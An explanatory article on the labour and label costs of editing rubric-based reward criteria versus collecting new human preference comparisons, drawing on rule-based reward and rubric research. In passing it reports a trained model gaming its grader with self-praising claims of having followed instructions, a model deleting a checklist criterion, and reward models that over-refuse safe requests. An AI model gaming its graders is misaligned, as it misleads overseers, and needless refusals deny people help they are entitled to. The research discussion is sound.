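# The full cost of editing a reward criterion compared with collecting new human comparisons

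## What does it take to change a reward criterion, and why is it said to be cheap?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use later stages of training to turn it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a set of requests, called training prompts, and each answer receives a score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A developer who wants different behavior from this stage has to change the reward.

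The reward for open-ended answers usually comes from a reward model or a rubric. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers to predict which answers people prefer. A rubric is a set of written criteria that another language model checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) dates the spread of rubrics as reward signals to 2025 and 2026. Part of their appeal is the claim that when the wanted behavior changes, the developer can rewrite a sentence, whereas a reward model would need people to judge a new batch of answers.

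### Learning the reward from comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, is the classic description of the first route. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of good answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Then, across 33,000 prompts, a team of 40 contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. Each ranking yields human comparisons, which are judgments of which of two or more answers to one prompt is better. The researchers used these to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Finally, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000 that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm pushed the language model toward higher scores. The researchers could collect new comparisons and repeat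 the training of both models as often as they liked.

The reward model never receives the contractors' instructions and has to infer them from thousands of choices. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each choice combines everything into one verdict, so a comparison records which answer won but not whether it won on accuracy, tone or completeness.

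Human comparisons are awkward to revise when the rule changes, because they still reflect the old rule and contain no written version of it to edit. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI. Some annotators who ranked answers to requests about self-harm favored those with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other regions. Correcting that kind of preference often means relabeling old data or collecting more.

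### Scoring against written criteria

A criterion states what an answer should or should not do. A language model, called the grader, reads the answer and judges whether it meets each criterion. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI turned the grader's yes-or-no verdicts into a reward by dividing the total weight of the criteria an answer meets by the total weight of all the criteria. They gave an "essential" criterion a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

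Suppose a medical rubric has one criterion of each kind: the answer names the likely diagnosis (essential), says when to seek urgent care (important) and avoids recommending a dangerous drug (pitfall). An answer that leaves out urgent care scores 1.9 out of 2.6, or 0.73. If the developer decides that urgent-care advice is essential and raises its weight to 1.0, the same answer drops to 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66, without anyone labeling anything. This is a criterion edit, a change to the wording, boundary, weight or existence of a criterion that is meant to change the trained model's behavior. The example is the most favorable case for the claim that such edits are cheap, because it assumes that the grader already judges all three criteria correctly.

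Somebody has to establish that it does. A team at the investment company Vanguard, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, set out the sequence for a model that rewrites search queries:

1. Experts grade roughly 100 pairs of questions and rewrites on a scale of 0 to 2, and explain each grade.
2. The team condenses the explanations into four weighted criteria and writes them into the grader's instructions.
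3. The team compares the grader's scores with held-out expert labels, to see whether it separates strong rewrites from weak ones and ranks them as the experts did.
4. Reinforcement learning begins, with the grader scoring the model's rewrites.

A calibration set, which some papers call a gold set, is a set of answers labeled by people who know the criterion and used to tune and check a grader. Held-out labels are the ones not used for tuning, so the grader's accuracy on them is a fair estimate. Bansal and colleagues describe the expert effort as small and fixed, which is reasonable for one task with stable criteria. If an edit changes what the experts meant by the criterion, their labels may no longer apply.

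Experts may also have to write the criteria. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* calls the cost of this approach prohibitive. Language models can write the criteria instead. Gunjal and colleagues had one write 7 to 20 per prompt and compared the results on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. Training on model-written criteria gave a score of 35.9% when the model writing them could see a reference answer and 32.0% when it could not. Training on physicians' criteria gave 34.8%. So a model can write the criteria with little loss if it has something like expert knowledge to work from, which the reference answers supplied here.

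### How supporters put the claim

The argument predates most current rubric systems. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that trains a model on a short list of principles. One stated motive was "obviating the need to collect new human feedback labels when altering the objective", in contrast to the comparison route, which typically used tens of thousands of human preference labels. A language model guided by about ten principles compares pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from those comparisons. Changing a principle therefore still requires new comparisons and a retrained reward model, but people don't have to make the comparisons for harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, and crowdworkers had written many of the harmful prompts in earlier work.

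The best-known form of the claim came a year later in OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023), which describes a system that cuts the cycle of a content-policy change "from months to hours". Once someone has written a policy guideline, policy experts choose a small number of examples and label them according to it. GPT-4 then uses the guideline to label the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the guideline and clarify the text. They repeat the labeling and clarifying until they are satisfied with the policy.

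Expert labeling is thus the first step after drafting. OpenAI does not say how many examples the experts label or how long they spend on them, and "hours" measures how long the loop takes, not the labor involved. The company also expected people freed from routine moderation to concentrate on the complex edge cases that policy refinement needs most, so it was forecasting less labor overall, but harder labor.

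The 2023 figure is also hard to apply to the training of chat models because OpenAI was describing a classifier, which reads content and decides whether it breaks a policy. If the classifier reads the policy each time it runs, new wording takes effect at once. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a newer system of this type and reports that an internal version, Safety Reasoner, lets the company update live policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. But OpenAI first had to train Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments. The company also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

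For a chat model, by contrast, the rubric shapes training, so editing it later does not change a model that has already finished training. Yet OpenAI made the broader claim about chat models in 2024. According to its paper *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, developers can quickly update rule-based rewards by modifying or adding rules, "without the need for extensive retraining".

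The post does not specify what can avoid extensive retraining, but the accompanying paper suggests that the claim holds for the reward itself. In the system that Mu and colleagues built, the rule-based part of the reward is a weighted sum of around twenty features for each type of response, and fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop. A reward model learned from comparisons is vastly larger. The chat model still needs another round of reinforcement learning, and the paper assumes that the developer periodically fine-tunes the model to match an updated specification.

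OpenAI publishes its intended model behavior in a document called the Model Spec, but its models' actual behavior can differ from the current text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that "Model training may lag behind Model Spec updates". OpenAI usually aims to keep the text zero to three months ahead of the models.

### Three kinds of edit

The work that remains after someone edits a criterion's text depends on what the edit changes. The example policy in Mu and colleagues illustrates this. It sorts requests into categories and assigns each category a response type: comply, refuse briefly with an apology (a hard refusal), or decline while acknowledging the person's distress (a soft refusal).

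*Rewording a rule on a topic already covered* leaves every request in its category. Suppose the developer decides that hard refusals no longer need an apology. The grader already detects apologies, and the labels showing which answers contain one remain correct. Only the value placed on an apology changes. Redefining "judgmental" language is also rewording, but it would take more work because experts would have to review the answers they had labeled under the old definition. From outside, the two changes look about equally small.

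*Moving a boundary* puts some requests into a different category. Under the example policy, the model should comply when a user asks for a story whose main character dies by suicide, and should give a soft refusal when a user expresses a wish to self-harm. If a developer decides that some of the fiction requests belong on the refusal side, complying with them becomes wrong, and those prompts need new category labels. Boundary prompts are hard to label because they are so close to the line that a small change in the rule changes the right response. People who know the policy well have to label them, and training needs enough of them for the model to learn where the new line is.

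Adding a rule in a new expert field requires knowledge that the developer's staff may not have. In October 2025 OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking and emotional dependence on the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes five steps: define the problem, begin to measure it, validate the definitions and policies with outside experts, train the model and adjust the product, then measure again. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal responses, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses and agreed 71% to 77% of the time. This large program covered several conditions, so its staffing doesn't show what a single added rule would cost. The agreement rate matters for any such rule, however, because a single clinician's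 label is an unreliable standard for a grader if two clinicians differ on about one answer in four.

Real updates mix these kinds of change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 revision of the Model Spec clarified principles on relational interactions with teenagers and on false premises, removed outdated guidance, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

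### What belongs in the account

There are six costs between deciding to change a reward criterion and having a model that behaves accordingly. Several of them also apply to collecting new human comparisons.

| Cost line | Editing a criterion | Collecting new comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Staff or experts draft the criterion and decide the hard cases | The same decisions, written up as instructions for labelers |
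| Expert labels | Experts label a calibration set and hold part of it out | No grader to calibrate; labelers supply comparisons, and reviewers audit samples of them |
| Prompts | Requests that exercise the new rule, including boundary prompts | The same |
| Grader tuning | Staff revise the grader's instructions until its verdicts match the labels | None, though staff revise the labelers' instructions in a similar way |
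| Training compute | A reinforcement learning run, plus the grader's work on each answer | A reinforcement learning run, plus retraining of the reward model |
| Final checks | Tests and human review of the trained model | The same |

Researchers have to write down what makes an answer good whether they use a grader or collect human comparisons. Annotators need instructions precise enough that different people reach the same judgment, and Mu and colleagues observe that such instructions, with their examples, suit a grader just as well. Both methods also need similar tuning. A team using a grader reads its mistakes and rewrites its prompt, while a team collecting comparisons reviews a sample of labels every week and sends out clearer instructions. But when someone finds a fault late, a corrected grader can be applied to all the data immediately, whereas faulty comparisons may have to be thrown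 out and collected again.

Grading with a rubric can take more computation than scoring with a reward model. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt during training. With 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and a separate verdict on each, a grader would make between 112 and 320 judgments per prompt, where a reward model would produce 16 scores. A grader that reads the whole rubric at once and gives one overall mark avoids most of this extra computation, and in their tests it also trained the better model. However, a single mark doesn't show which criterion changed the score.

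Editing a reward criterion is said to be cheap in terms of marginal cost, which is the cost of one more edit once the grader, prompts and training system exist. A developer making a tenth edit can reuse most of what the first one required. But a company that already has trained labelers, working instructions and a large stock of comparisons also has a big head start on its next change, so the fair comparison is between one more edit and one more batch of comparisons. If a training run was due anyway, it doesn't add to the cost of either.

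## What did the best-documented system spend on human labels?

OpenAI's 2024 claim that developers can quickly update a rule-based reward is based on Mu and colleagues' system. The system is old by the field's standards, and its grader was only about the size of GPT-4. But their paper counts the human labels used for both the rules and an alternative model trained on human comparisons, while later lab publications are much less complete.

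The rules cover erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The system calculates the reward by adding the rules' weighted sum to the score from an ordinary reward model, which learned only from human comparisons of helpfulness.

### The labels on each side

For the rival model, annotators had a model generate four answers to each of the same training prompts. They rated every answer from 1 to 7 under detailed instructions, and supplied an ideal answer by copying a good one or writing their own. The annotators already knew the policies and had spent several months labeling similar prompts. Their ratings served as comparisons for training a reward model.

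| Input | Rule-based reward | Human-data baseline |
|---|---|---|
| People labeling | The researchers | Experienced annotators |
| Answers labeled | 518 (351 for tuning the grader, 167 for testing) | About 27,000 |
| Form of the label | Yes or no on each relevant criterion | A rating from 1 to 7, plus an ideal answer for each prompt |
| Training prompts | About 6,700, sorted by a classifier | The same prompts, sorted by people |
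| Synthetic answers | Four per prompt, for fitting the weights | None for fitting weights |
| Helpfulness reward data | Existing human comparisons | The same |

The annotators thus rated about 50 times as many answers as the researchers labeled. (The prompt total includes 880 that the team set aside for testing. Without them the ratio is about 45.)

The gap narrows if we count judgments instead of answers. An answer that should comply with the request has 13 relevant criteria, a hard refusal has 15 and a soft refusal has 18. If the researchers judged every answer on all its relevant criteria, they made about 7,600 yes-or-no judgments, and the annotators made only three or four times as many ratings. However, checking whether an answer contains an apology takes seconds, while rating it from 1 to 7 requires weighing all the rules together. The annotators also had to find four varied answers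 and an ideal one.

Mu and colleagues give no hours or wages for either group. The two sets of labels would cost the same only if one answer labeled by a researcher cost as much as 50 rated by annotators. Researchers cost more and recorded more detail, but that probably didn't make each answer 50 times as expensive. So building the system this way seems to have saved money, though likely less than the difference in the number of answers suggests.

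The 518 labels may not have measured the grader's accuracy well. OpenAI used the same set to tune the grader's instructions and to calculate its accuracy, according to the notes to the released data, *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024). The paper also reports accuracy on the whole calibration set rather than on the 167 test answers. The largest grader's average of 93.6% therefore probably includes answers that the researchers had used to tune it, which would make the figure somewhat too high.

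### Human work outside the 518

The researchers also sorted 1,338 evaluation prompts by hand into the policy's categories. Experienced team members then read three models' answers to another 353 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. They recorded the type of response each prompt called for and the type each answer was, about 1,400 further judgments in total. Checking the trained models therefore involved more labeled items than calibrating the grader did. A team relying on human comparisons would need the same checks.

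The method also requires sorting the training prompts by the type of response they call for. Mu and colleagues did this with a moderation classifier they had trained to detect unsafe content. Its labels agreed with people's on 85% of the prompts it marked for compliance, 90% of those it marked for hard refusal and 96% of those it marked for soft refusal. They acknowledge that a team with no such classifier for its topic may have extra work to do. The researchers still used the human labels collected for the baseline to balance the prompt mix in the rule-based model's main training run.

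The largest human input was the comparisons used to train the helpfulness reward model. They made up about 99% of the baseline's reward-model data, and both systems used them. The rules replaced the other 1%, which was the annotators' safety data. On safety prompts, the rules worked almost as well without the helpfulness score. When the researchers dropped it for those prompts, the medium-sized model's main result fell only from 94.1 to 92.7. On all other prompts, training still depended on the human comparisons.

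The paper also doesn't count the work of deciding on the policy. It assumes that the relevant people have already discussed and agreed on it. Lilian Weng, a co-author who then headed safety systems at OpenAI, suggested in VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI’s new alignment research* that this work was a large part of the problem. She said her team spent a lot of time discussing the nuances of a policy, and by the end the policy might already have changed. People still have to hold these discussions when they use a rule-based reward, though it can shorten the labeling that follows.

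### What the labels bought

The paper's main measure is an F1 score, which here combines the share of answers free of disallowed content with the share of safe requests the model did not refuse. It is high only when both are high. In the blind human evaluation, the rule-based model scored 97.1 and the human-data model 91.7.

Nearly all of that gap comes from over-refusal. The human-data model gave no unsafe answers in this evaluation but refused about 15% of the safe requests. The rule-based model refused about 3% and gave unsafe answers a little under 3% of the time. A third model, trained with no safety data, also beat the human-data model, with an F1 of 95.8. But on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, this third model avoided unsafe content only 69% of the time, against 96% for the rule-based model and 99.8% for the human-data model. A developer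 mainly worried about dangerous answers could reasonably have preferred the human data.

Mu and colleagues tested whether rules make better use of scarce labels by cutting the human data to 518 answers and retraining with all the training prompts. They ran this test and several others on a medium-sized model and scored it automatically.

| Safety data behind the reward | F1, medium model |
|---|---|
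| Human data, full set | 85.7 |
| Human data, cut to 518 answers | 81.5 |
| Rules | 94.1 |
| Human data (full set) plus rules | 93.9 |
| Outdated human data | 87.7 |
| Outdated human data plus rules | 94.2 |

The appendix that gives these scores appears to have two column headings swapped for the models trained on the new human data. As printed, it shows these models refusing few safe requests and giving many unsafe answers, the opposite of what the main text reports. The F1 score is the same with either order of headings.

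With equal numbers of labeled answers, the rule-based system scored 94.1 and the reward model trained on human labels scored 81.5. Mu and colleagues call this a ballpark comparison because different people labeled the two sets. The labels also served different purposes. The reward model had to learn where the line between complying and refusing lies from 518 answers, which cover only about 130 prompts at four answers each. In the rule-based system, the written policy and a capable grader already supplied that knowledge, and the 518 labels only helped to tune and check the grader. The automated scoring may also favor the rules, because it uses the same criteria and the same size of grader as the reward. The researchers acknowledge the risk of shared errors, which is one reason they also ran the human evaluation.

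Cutting the human data by 98% lowered the model's score by only about four points, and even with the full set it scored more than eight points below the rule-based model. Something other than the number of labels was limiting the human-data model's performance.

### How the researchers repaired the human data

The first model trained on the human data was much worse than the one reported in the results. It refused every safe request in the evaluation set, which also gave it a perfect safety score.

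Mu and colleagues traced this to the mix of answers the annotators had rated. The instructions called for varied answers but did not say how often a safe request should come with an example of a bad refusal, and only a third of the safe requests had one. Across the data, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The reward model learned to score refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers, even though safety data was only 1% of its training data.

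To make the repair, the researchers wrote a list of about 50 refusals. For each safe request, they replaced one of the less-than-ideal answers with a refusal from the list, then retrained the reward model and the chat model. They did not need annotators to rate the new answers, because refusing a safe request was already bad under the policy.

Mu and colleagues fairly use this episode to argue for rules, since a rule against refusing safe requests would have penalized the behavior as soon as it appeared, without a reward model in between. But when a written policy determines which answer should win, staff can sometimes edit the comparison data much as they would edit a rule, so the episode also weakens the usual view that developers can only discard human comparisons and collect new ones. The wasted training run was probably the expensive part of this repair, and a faulty grader can waste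 a run too.

### The closest the paper comes to an edit

In one experiment, Mu and colleagues trained a model with older safety data that no longer matched the current policy, and it refused too many safe requests. Adding the rules to the reward model trained on that data reduced over-refusals by about ten percentage points, improved safety slightly, and raised F1 from 87.7 to 94.2. Adding them to the over-cautious reward model trained on the new human data also raised F1, from 85.7 to 93.9. So a developer with stale or badly balanced comparisons may be able to correct for them without relabeling.

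That is useful evidence for the supporters' claim, but it doesn't measure an edit. The researchers added the whole rule set, with its grader, 518 labels and fitted weights, and they don't report how the old policy differed from the new one. The outdated data also produced a slightly higher F1 than the new human data, so this score cannot mainly reflect the data's age.

The paper measures what it takes to build a system, but none of its experiments changes one criterion in a working set of rules and records how many labels, prompts and hours the change needed. Mu and colleagues write that fixing a mistake is generally much faster with rules than with human data, which is plausible, but they give no times or prices for either. OpenAI could probably have provided them. It says it had used rule-based rewards in its safety work since the launch of GPT-4, more than a year before the paper came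 out, and it had presumably revised some rules in that time.

### What labs have disclosed since

In 2025, OpenAI changed how its policy on illicit behavior decides what the model may answer. The test used to be whether a user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier to carry out (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). For example, the model can now give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, where it would once have refused. OpenAI changed its training method at the same time, so that the reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score.

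In the final checks, automated graders scored four answers from each model to each of about 9,000 prompts. For another 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, three to five people reviewed each pair of answers, for a total of at least 6,000 reviews. That is far more than the 518 labels of 2024, but the reviews served a different purpose. Because the reviewers never saw the policy and used their own sense of what is safe, their ratings could show whether people liked the new behavior but not whether the graders applied the new rule correctly. Yuan and colleagues do not report how many labels they used to calibrate those graders.

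The disclosures about mental health have the same gap. According to OpenAI, clinicians reviewed about 1,800 responses for the October 2025 update, including 677 on general mental health, 630 on suicide and self-harm, and 507 on emotional reliance. They compared the trained model with GPT-4o, an older one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company created two new automated tests because its existing set did not cover emotional reliance or signs of psychosis and mania. On the mental health test, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% in the August model to 93% in the October one. The low starting score is partly by design, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The company does not say how often the automated graders agreed with the clinicians.

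Another update in May 2026 was meant to help the model detect risk that builds up over a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that mental health experts again helped revise the policies and training. It reports more than 4,000 evaluations of the short safety notes that a model writes about earlier conversations, but doesn't give the number of expert labels or the cost.

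OpenAI has published the accuracy of its policy-reading classifiers but not the size of the labeled set. Its *Technical Report* (2025) gives a model several policies at once and counts it as correct only if it matches the expert labels on all of them. The company's internal Safety Reasoner did this 52% of the time, and the two public models did it 44% and 46% of the time. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher, since a classifier that was right 94% of the time on each of ten unrelated policies would get all ten right only 54% of the time. Still, the results suggest that a grader can read a new policy immediately and keep making mistakes that only labeled examples would reveal.

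The most specific label counts come from *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which a Meta team trained a grader to check whether answers follow complicated instructions. A contractor's annotators marked whether each answer met each criterion and explained why. The team used about 5,000 prompts in the first stage of training the grader and about 14,000 in the second, and the grader's F1 agreement with people rose from 0.515 to 0.728. The team also collected thousands of expert-written rubrics to train a separate model to write new ones.

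This is far more human effort than OpenAI's 518 answers, but it may not be necessary. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 on the same test with none of this training. Meta's labels had brought its own model level with o3-mini, a stronger model that was already available, and today's models are much stronger still. A team starting now could probably skip most of the labels that Meta used for training, but it would still need held-out labels to check whether skipping them works.

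He and colleagues also report making a small criterion edit. Early in their experiments, the chat model learned to add lines such as a claim that it had followed all the instructions, which earned it undeserved higher scores from the grader. The team added two criteria to every rubric, one against artifacts such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that break off before the end. The problem went away and tended to return when they removed the criteria. They mention no new expert labels for this edit, so it is a good example of a cheap one, but it was also an easy case because recognizing self-praise in an answer takes no expert knowledge.

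Some recent papers from outside the large AI labs report how much human labeling they used to check a grader. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports about 500 person-hours of skilled work to label whether outputs met their rubrics, for a benchmark spanning several domains. *Rubricon* (2026) avoided that work by testing its grader on more than 3,400 judgments that experts had already made for another benchmark. Reused labels can show that a model is generally good at applying criteria, but they provide little evidence about how well it applies a newly rewritten one.

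*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, November 2026) gives the most detailed account of a repeat check. The researchers used Jev, a commercial safety classifier, as a reward and wanted to know what to retest when its maker released a new version. They had set the classifier's confidence threshold with 100 labeled examples. When the new version came out, they ran it on 4,324 stored examples for $0.14. Its verdicts matched the old version's on at least 98% of the examples in each dataset, and the threshold still held.

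The procedure also includes examining training runs that use the new version. Where the results are unclear, people read the trained model's answers. Two annotators labeled 200 such answers and found ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently rated safe. No other language model the team tried as a judge, including the strongest, caught more than one of the ten, so a better grader would not have replaced the human audit.

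Rechecking the changed grader cost 14 cents because the rule was the same, so the human labels were as valid as before. If the definition of harm had changed, someone would first have had to work out which of the 4,324 labels were still right.

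## How many expert-labeled examples does a changed criterion need?

Experts label each answer using the criterion's wording at the time, so a later edit can invalidate their labels. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends storing the rubric version and each expert's original judgment with every label, so that people can later tell which definition the experts used.

### Which old labels survive

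The number of new examples needed depends largely on whether the experts labeled each criterion separately. If they did, the labels for the other criteria remain valid when one is edited. If they gave each answer a single pass or fail, a change to any criterion can make that label wrong. But if an answer must meet every criterion to pass, adding one can turn a pass into a fail but not the reverse, so the old fails remain valid.

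With separate labels, the example policy from Mu and colleagues works out as follows.

| Edit | Labels that stand | Labels experts must review or add |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how much an apology counts | All | None |
| Narrowing the definition of "judgmental" | Answers labeled not judgmental | Answers labeled judgmental |
| Widening that definition | Answers labeled judgmental | Answers labeled not judgmental |
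| Moving some fiction about suicide from compliance to soft refusal | Answers to requests that stay in their category | The category of each request near the line, and answers to requests that move |
| Adding a rule in a new field | Labels for every other criterion | Every label for the new rule |

When a request changes category, a label saying that an answer contains an apology is still correct. But more criteria apply to soft refusals than to complying answers, so experts will need to add some missing labels. Most of the stored answers to those requests will also be compliant, so the team will need examples of good and bad soft refusals.

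The surviving labels are also a poor test of whether the grader applies the edited criterion. If a narrower definition changes the correct label on 5% of answers, a grader that still applies the old definition loses only five percentage points of accuracy. Graders can fail to follow a changed criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria while keeping the conversations and answers fixed. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of pairs in one test and 32.2% in another. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand.

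Recent graders seem to follow a criterion's text much more closely. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three current Claude models grade the same reports against different checklists. The share of correct reports that passed ranged from 2% to 100% depending on the checklist, but changing the grader moved it by only a few points. A team with a strong grader can therefore expect most edits to have some effect, but it still needs labels on the affected answers to check whether that effect is the intended one.

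### The sample size for grader accuracy

Suppose experts label n answers drawn at random and the grader agrees with them on a share p. The standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the true accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of it about 95% of the time. Calling that margin e and solving for n gives:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

| Grader accuracy | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points |
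|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 246 | 683 | 1,537 |
| 90% | 138 | 384 | 864 |
| 95% | 73 | 203 | 456 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. At 90% accuracy, a random sample as large as OpenAI's 518-answer set would give a margin of about 2.6 percentage points. These counts are for one criterion. An edit that changes three criteria needs enough relevant answers for each, though experts can judge all three on the same answer.

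The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Answers to the same prompt are not, so four answers to each of 35 prompts provide less evidence than 140 answers to different prompts. The difference can be large. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) calculated what share of AI answers about medical images a hospital could accept without review while keeping the error rate below 20%. Five models had answered each question. When every answer counted as a separate observation, one confidence measure appeared to justify accepting 26.9% of answers. When they counted questions instead, the figure was 6.0%, and the threshold that accepted 26.9% exceeded the error limit on new questions.

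A team that only wants to know whether the edited grader is better than the old one can use fewer labels. It runs both versions on the same answers and asks experts to label only those where the verdicts differ. Where the verdicts match, both versions are right or both are wrong under the new rule, so those answers cannot affect the comparison. If 60 of 1,000 verdicts change, the experts label 60 answers. The team learns which version is more accurate and by how much, but not how accurate either one is.

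### Rare violations

If 2% of answers break the new rule, experts would have to label about 5,000 randomly sampled answers to find 100 violations. Even with 100 violations, they could measure a grader's 90% detection rate only to within about six points. Overall accuracy wouldn't show whether the grader detects violations, because a grader that never finds one would be right 98% of the time.

Jarmak gives an example in which every 1,000 answers include 950 routine ones, 30 borderline ones and 20 clear defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. Stratified sampling addresses this by setting the number of answers from each group, for example 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective.

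An overall accuracy figure then has to weight each group by its share of ordinary traffic. Suppose the grader is right on 39 of the routine answers, 28 of the borderline ones and 32 of the defects. It scores 82.5% on the 120 labeled answers, but 96.3% after weighting. For a safety rule, it is probably more useful to know that the grader missed 8 of the 40 defects.

Someone still has to find 40 defects. Having experts read only the answers the grader flags would show how often its flags are correct, but not how many violations it misses. Suppose 100 of 5,000 answers contain violations, and the grader flags 200 answers, including 80 of the violations. Experts can find those 80 by reading the 200 flagged answers. The other 20 are among the 4,800 unflagged answers, and a random sample of 300 of those would contain none more than a quarter of the time. Experts therefore have to read many more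 answers to estimate how many violations the grader misses than to check its flags.

Writing violations deliberately avoids the search for real ones, but invented violations may be easier to spot. It also makes plain accuracy misleading, because a checklist that fails almost everything scores well when most of the examples are flawed. One such checklist that Asgari and colleagues tested passed only 5.6% of correct reports, yet it would score 89% on a test set where 90% of the reports were flawed. They recommend reporting both the share of correct answers that pass and the share of flawed answers caught. They also recommend keeping at least two labeled examples of each rare flaw in each setting, because with only one, their automated check did not stop a model from deleting the criterion that caught the flaw.

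### Separate labels for tuning and testing

Without held-out labels, a test can miss errors that a revision introduces. Asgari and colleagues improved a checklist using 46 summaries from SummEdits, a dataset of summaries that people had marked as consistent or inconsistent with a source. They then let a model revise the checklist further. The new version passed only one fewer consistent summary among the same 46, so a test based on them accepted it. On 100 held-out summaries, the share of consistent ones that passed fell from 78.4% to 58.8%. RAND, a US research institute, similarly found that automated methods for improving a grader's prompt often overfitted their validation data.

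Jarmak adds that choosing a pass threshold counts as tuning, and that related prompts and variants of the same answer belong on the same side of the split.

When labels are scarce, it may be better to use most of them to test a grader than to improve it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues could use their labels to improve a confidence score or to set a safe threshold for it. With 1,000 labeled questions, using half to improve the score raised the share of answers they could accept from 6.8% to 37.6% across the five models. With 500, the share for one model was 48.7% when all the labels were used to set the threshold, compared with 5.1% when the labels were split. Rubrics differ from confidence scores, but the trade-off is similar, since a better grader is of little use if too few labels remain to show that it is better.

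### What small label sets have achieved

The idea that a few dozen labels might be enough is older than current graders. Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google tuned a policy classifier with as few as 80 labeled examples in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (2023). They kept the language model fixed and trained a short string of numbers placed before its input. On a test of deliberately tricky offensive messages, the larger of their two models reached an F1 score of 0.77 with 80 examples, compared with 0.67 for an older classifier trained on 24,000. They argued that one person could write the dataset for a policy and revise it within a day.

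Besides the 80 training examples, the researchers used up to 500 labeled examples to choose the best version of each classifier, and the dataset's test set held another 3,000. With 2,000 training examples, the larger model's score rose to 0.91. The smaller model also scored 0.91 with 2,000 examples but only 0.18 with 80, so the number of labels needed depended heavily on the model. Models have improved greatly since then, though Google still used several hundred expert labels for its ad-safety classifiers in 2025. Today, a small labeled set is useful mostly for showing where the grader misinterprets the policy.

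Asgari and colleagues provide the best recent evidence of this. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a checklist, a set of labeled answers and the grader's verdict on each answer, then asked it to revise the checklist. Each label was a single pass or fail with no explanation.

| Task | Labels used to revise | Correct answers passed, before and after | Flawed answers caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
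| Cloud security reports | 36 | 5.6% to about 82% | 98.6% to about 100% |
| Summary consistency | 46 | 72.5% to 78.4% | 79.6% to 81.6% |
| Faithfulness to sources | 48 | 42.9% to 71.4% | 91.1% to 89.3% |

The last two rows come from held-out answers. The security figures include the 36 reports used for the revision, and the researchers had planted the flaws, so no expert had to label anything. The first security checklist included requirements that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing each problem. A few dozen examples were enough to expose this large misunderstanding. A subtle change to a boundary would probably need more, because it would affect fewer of the examples.

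Testing took 100 labels for the summaries and 112 for faithfulness, more than revising did. Only 56 of those 112 responses were faithful, so the 71.4% pass rate among them has a margin of about 12 points. The improvement is much more certain, because 18 faithful responses went from fail to pass and only two went from pass to fail. A team could confidently adopt such a revision even if it knew the grader's accuracy only roughly.

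*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found similar numbers for essay scoring, where 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. Much of that error was severity, meaning that some graders consistently marked higher than others. A small set of examples corrects a uniform shift well, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that no overall adjustment of scores can correct a grader that ranks the answers in a different order.

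### The noise floor

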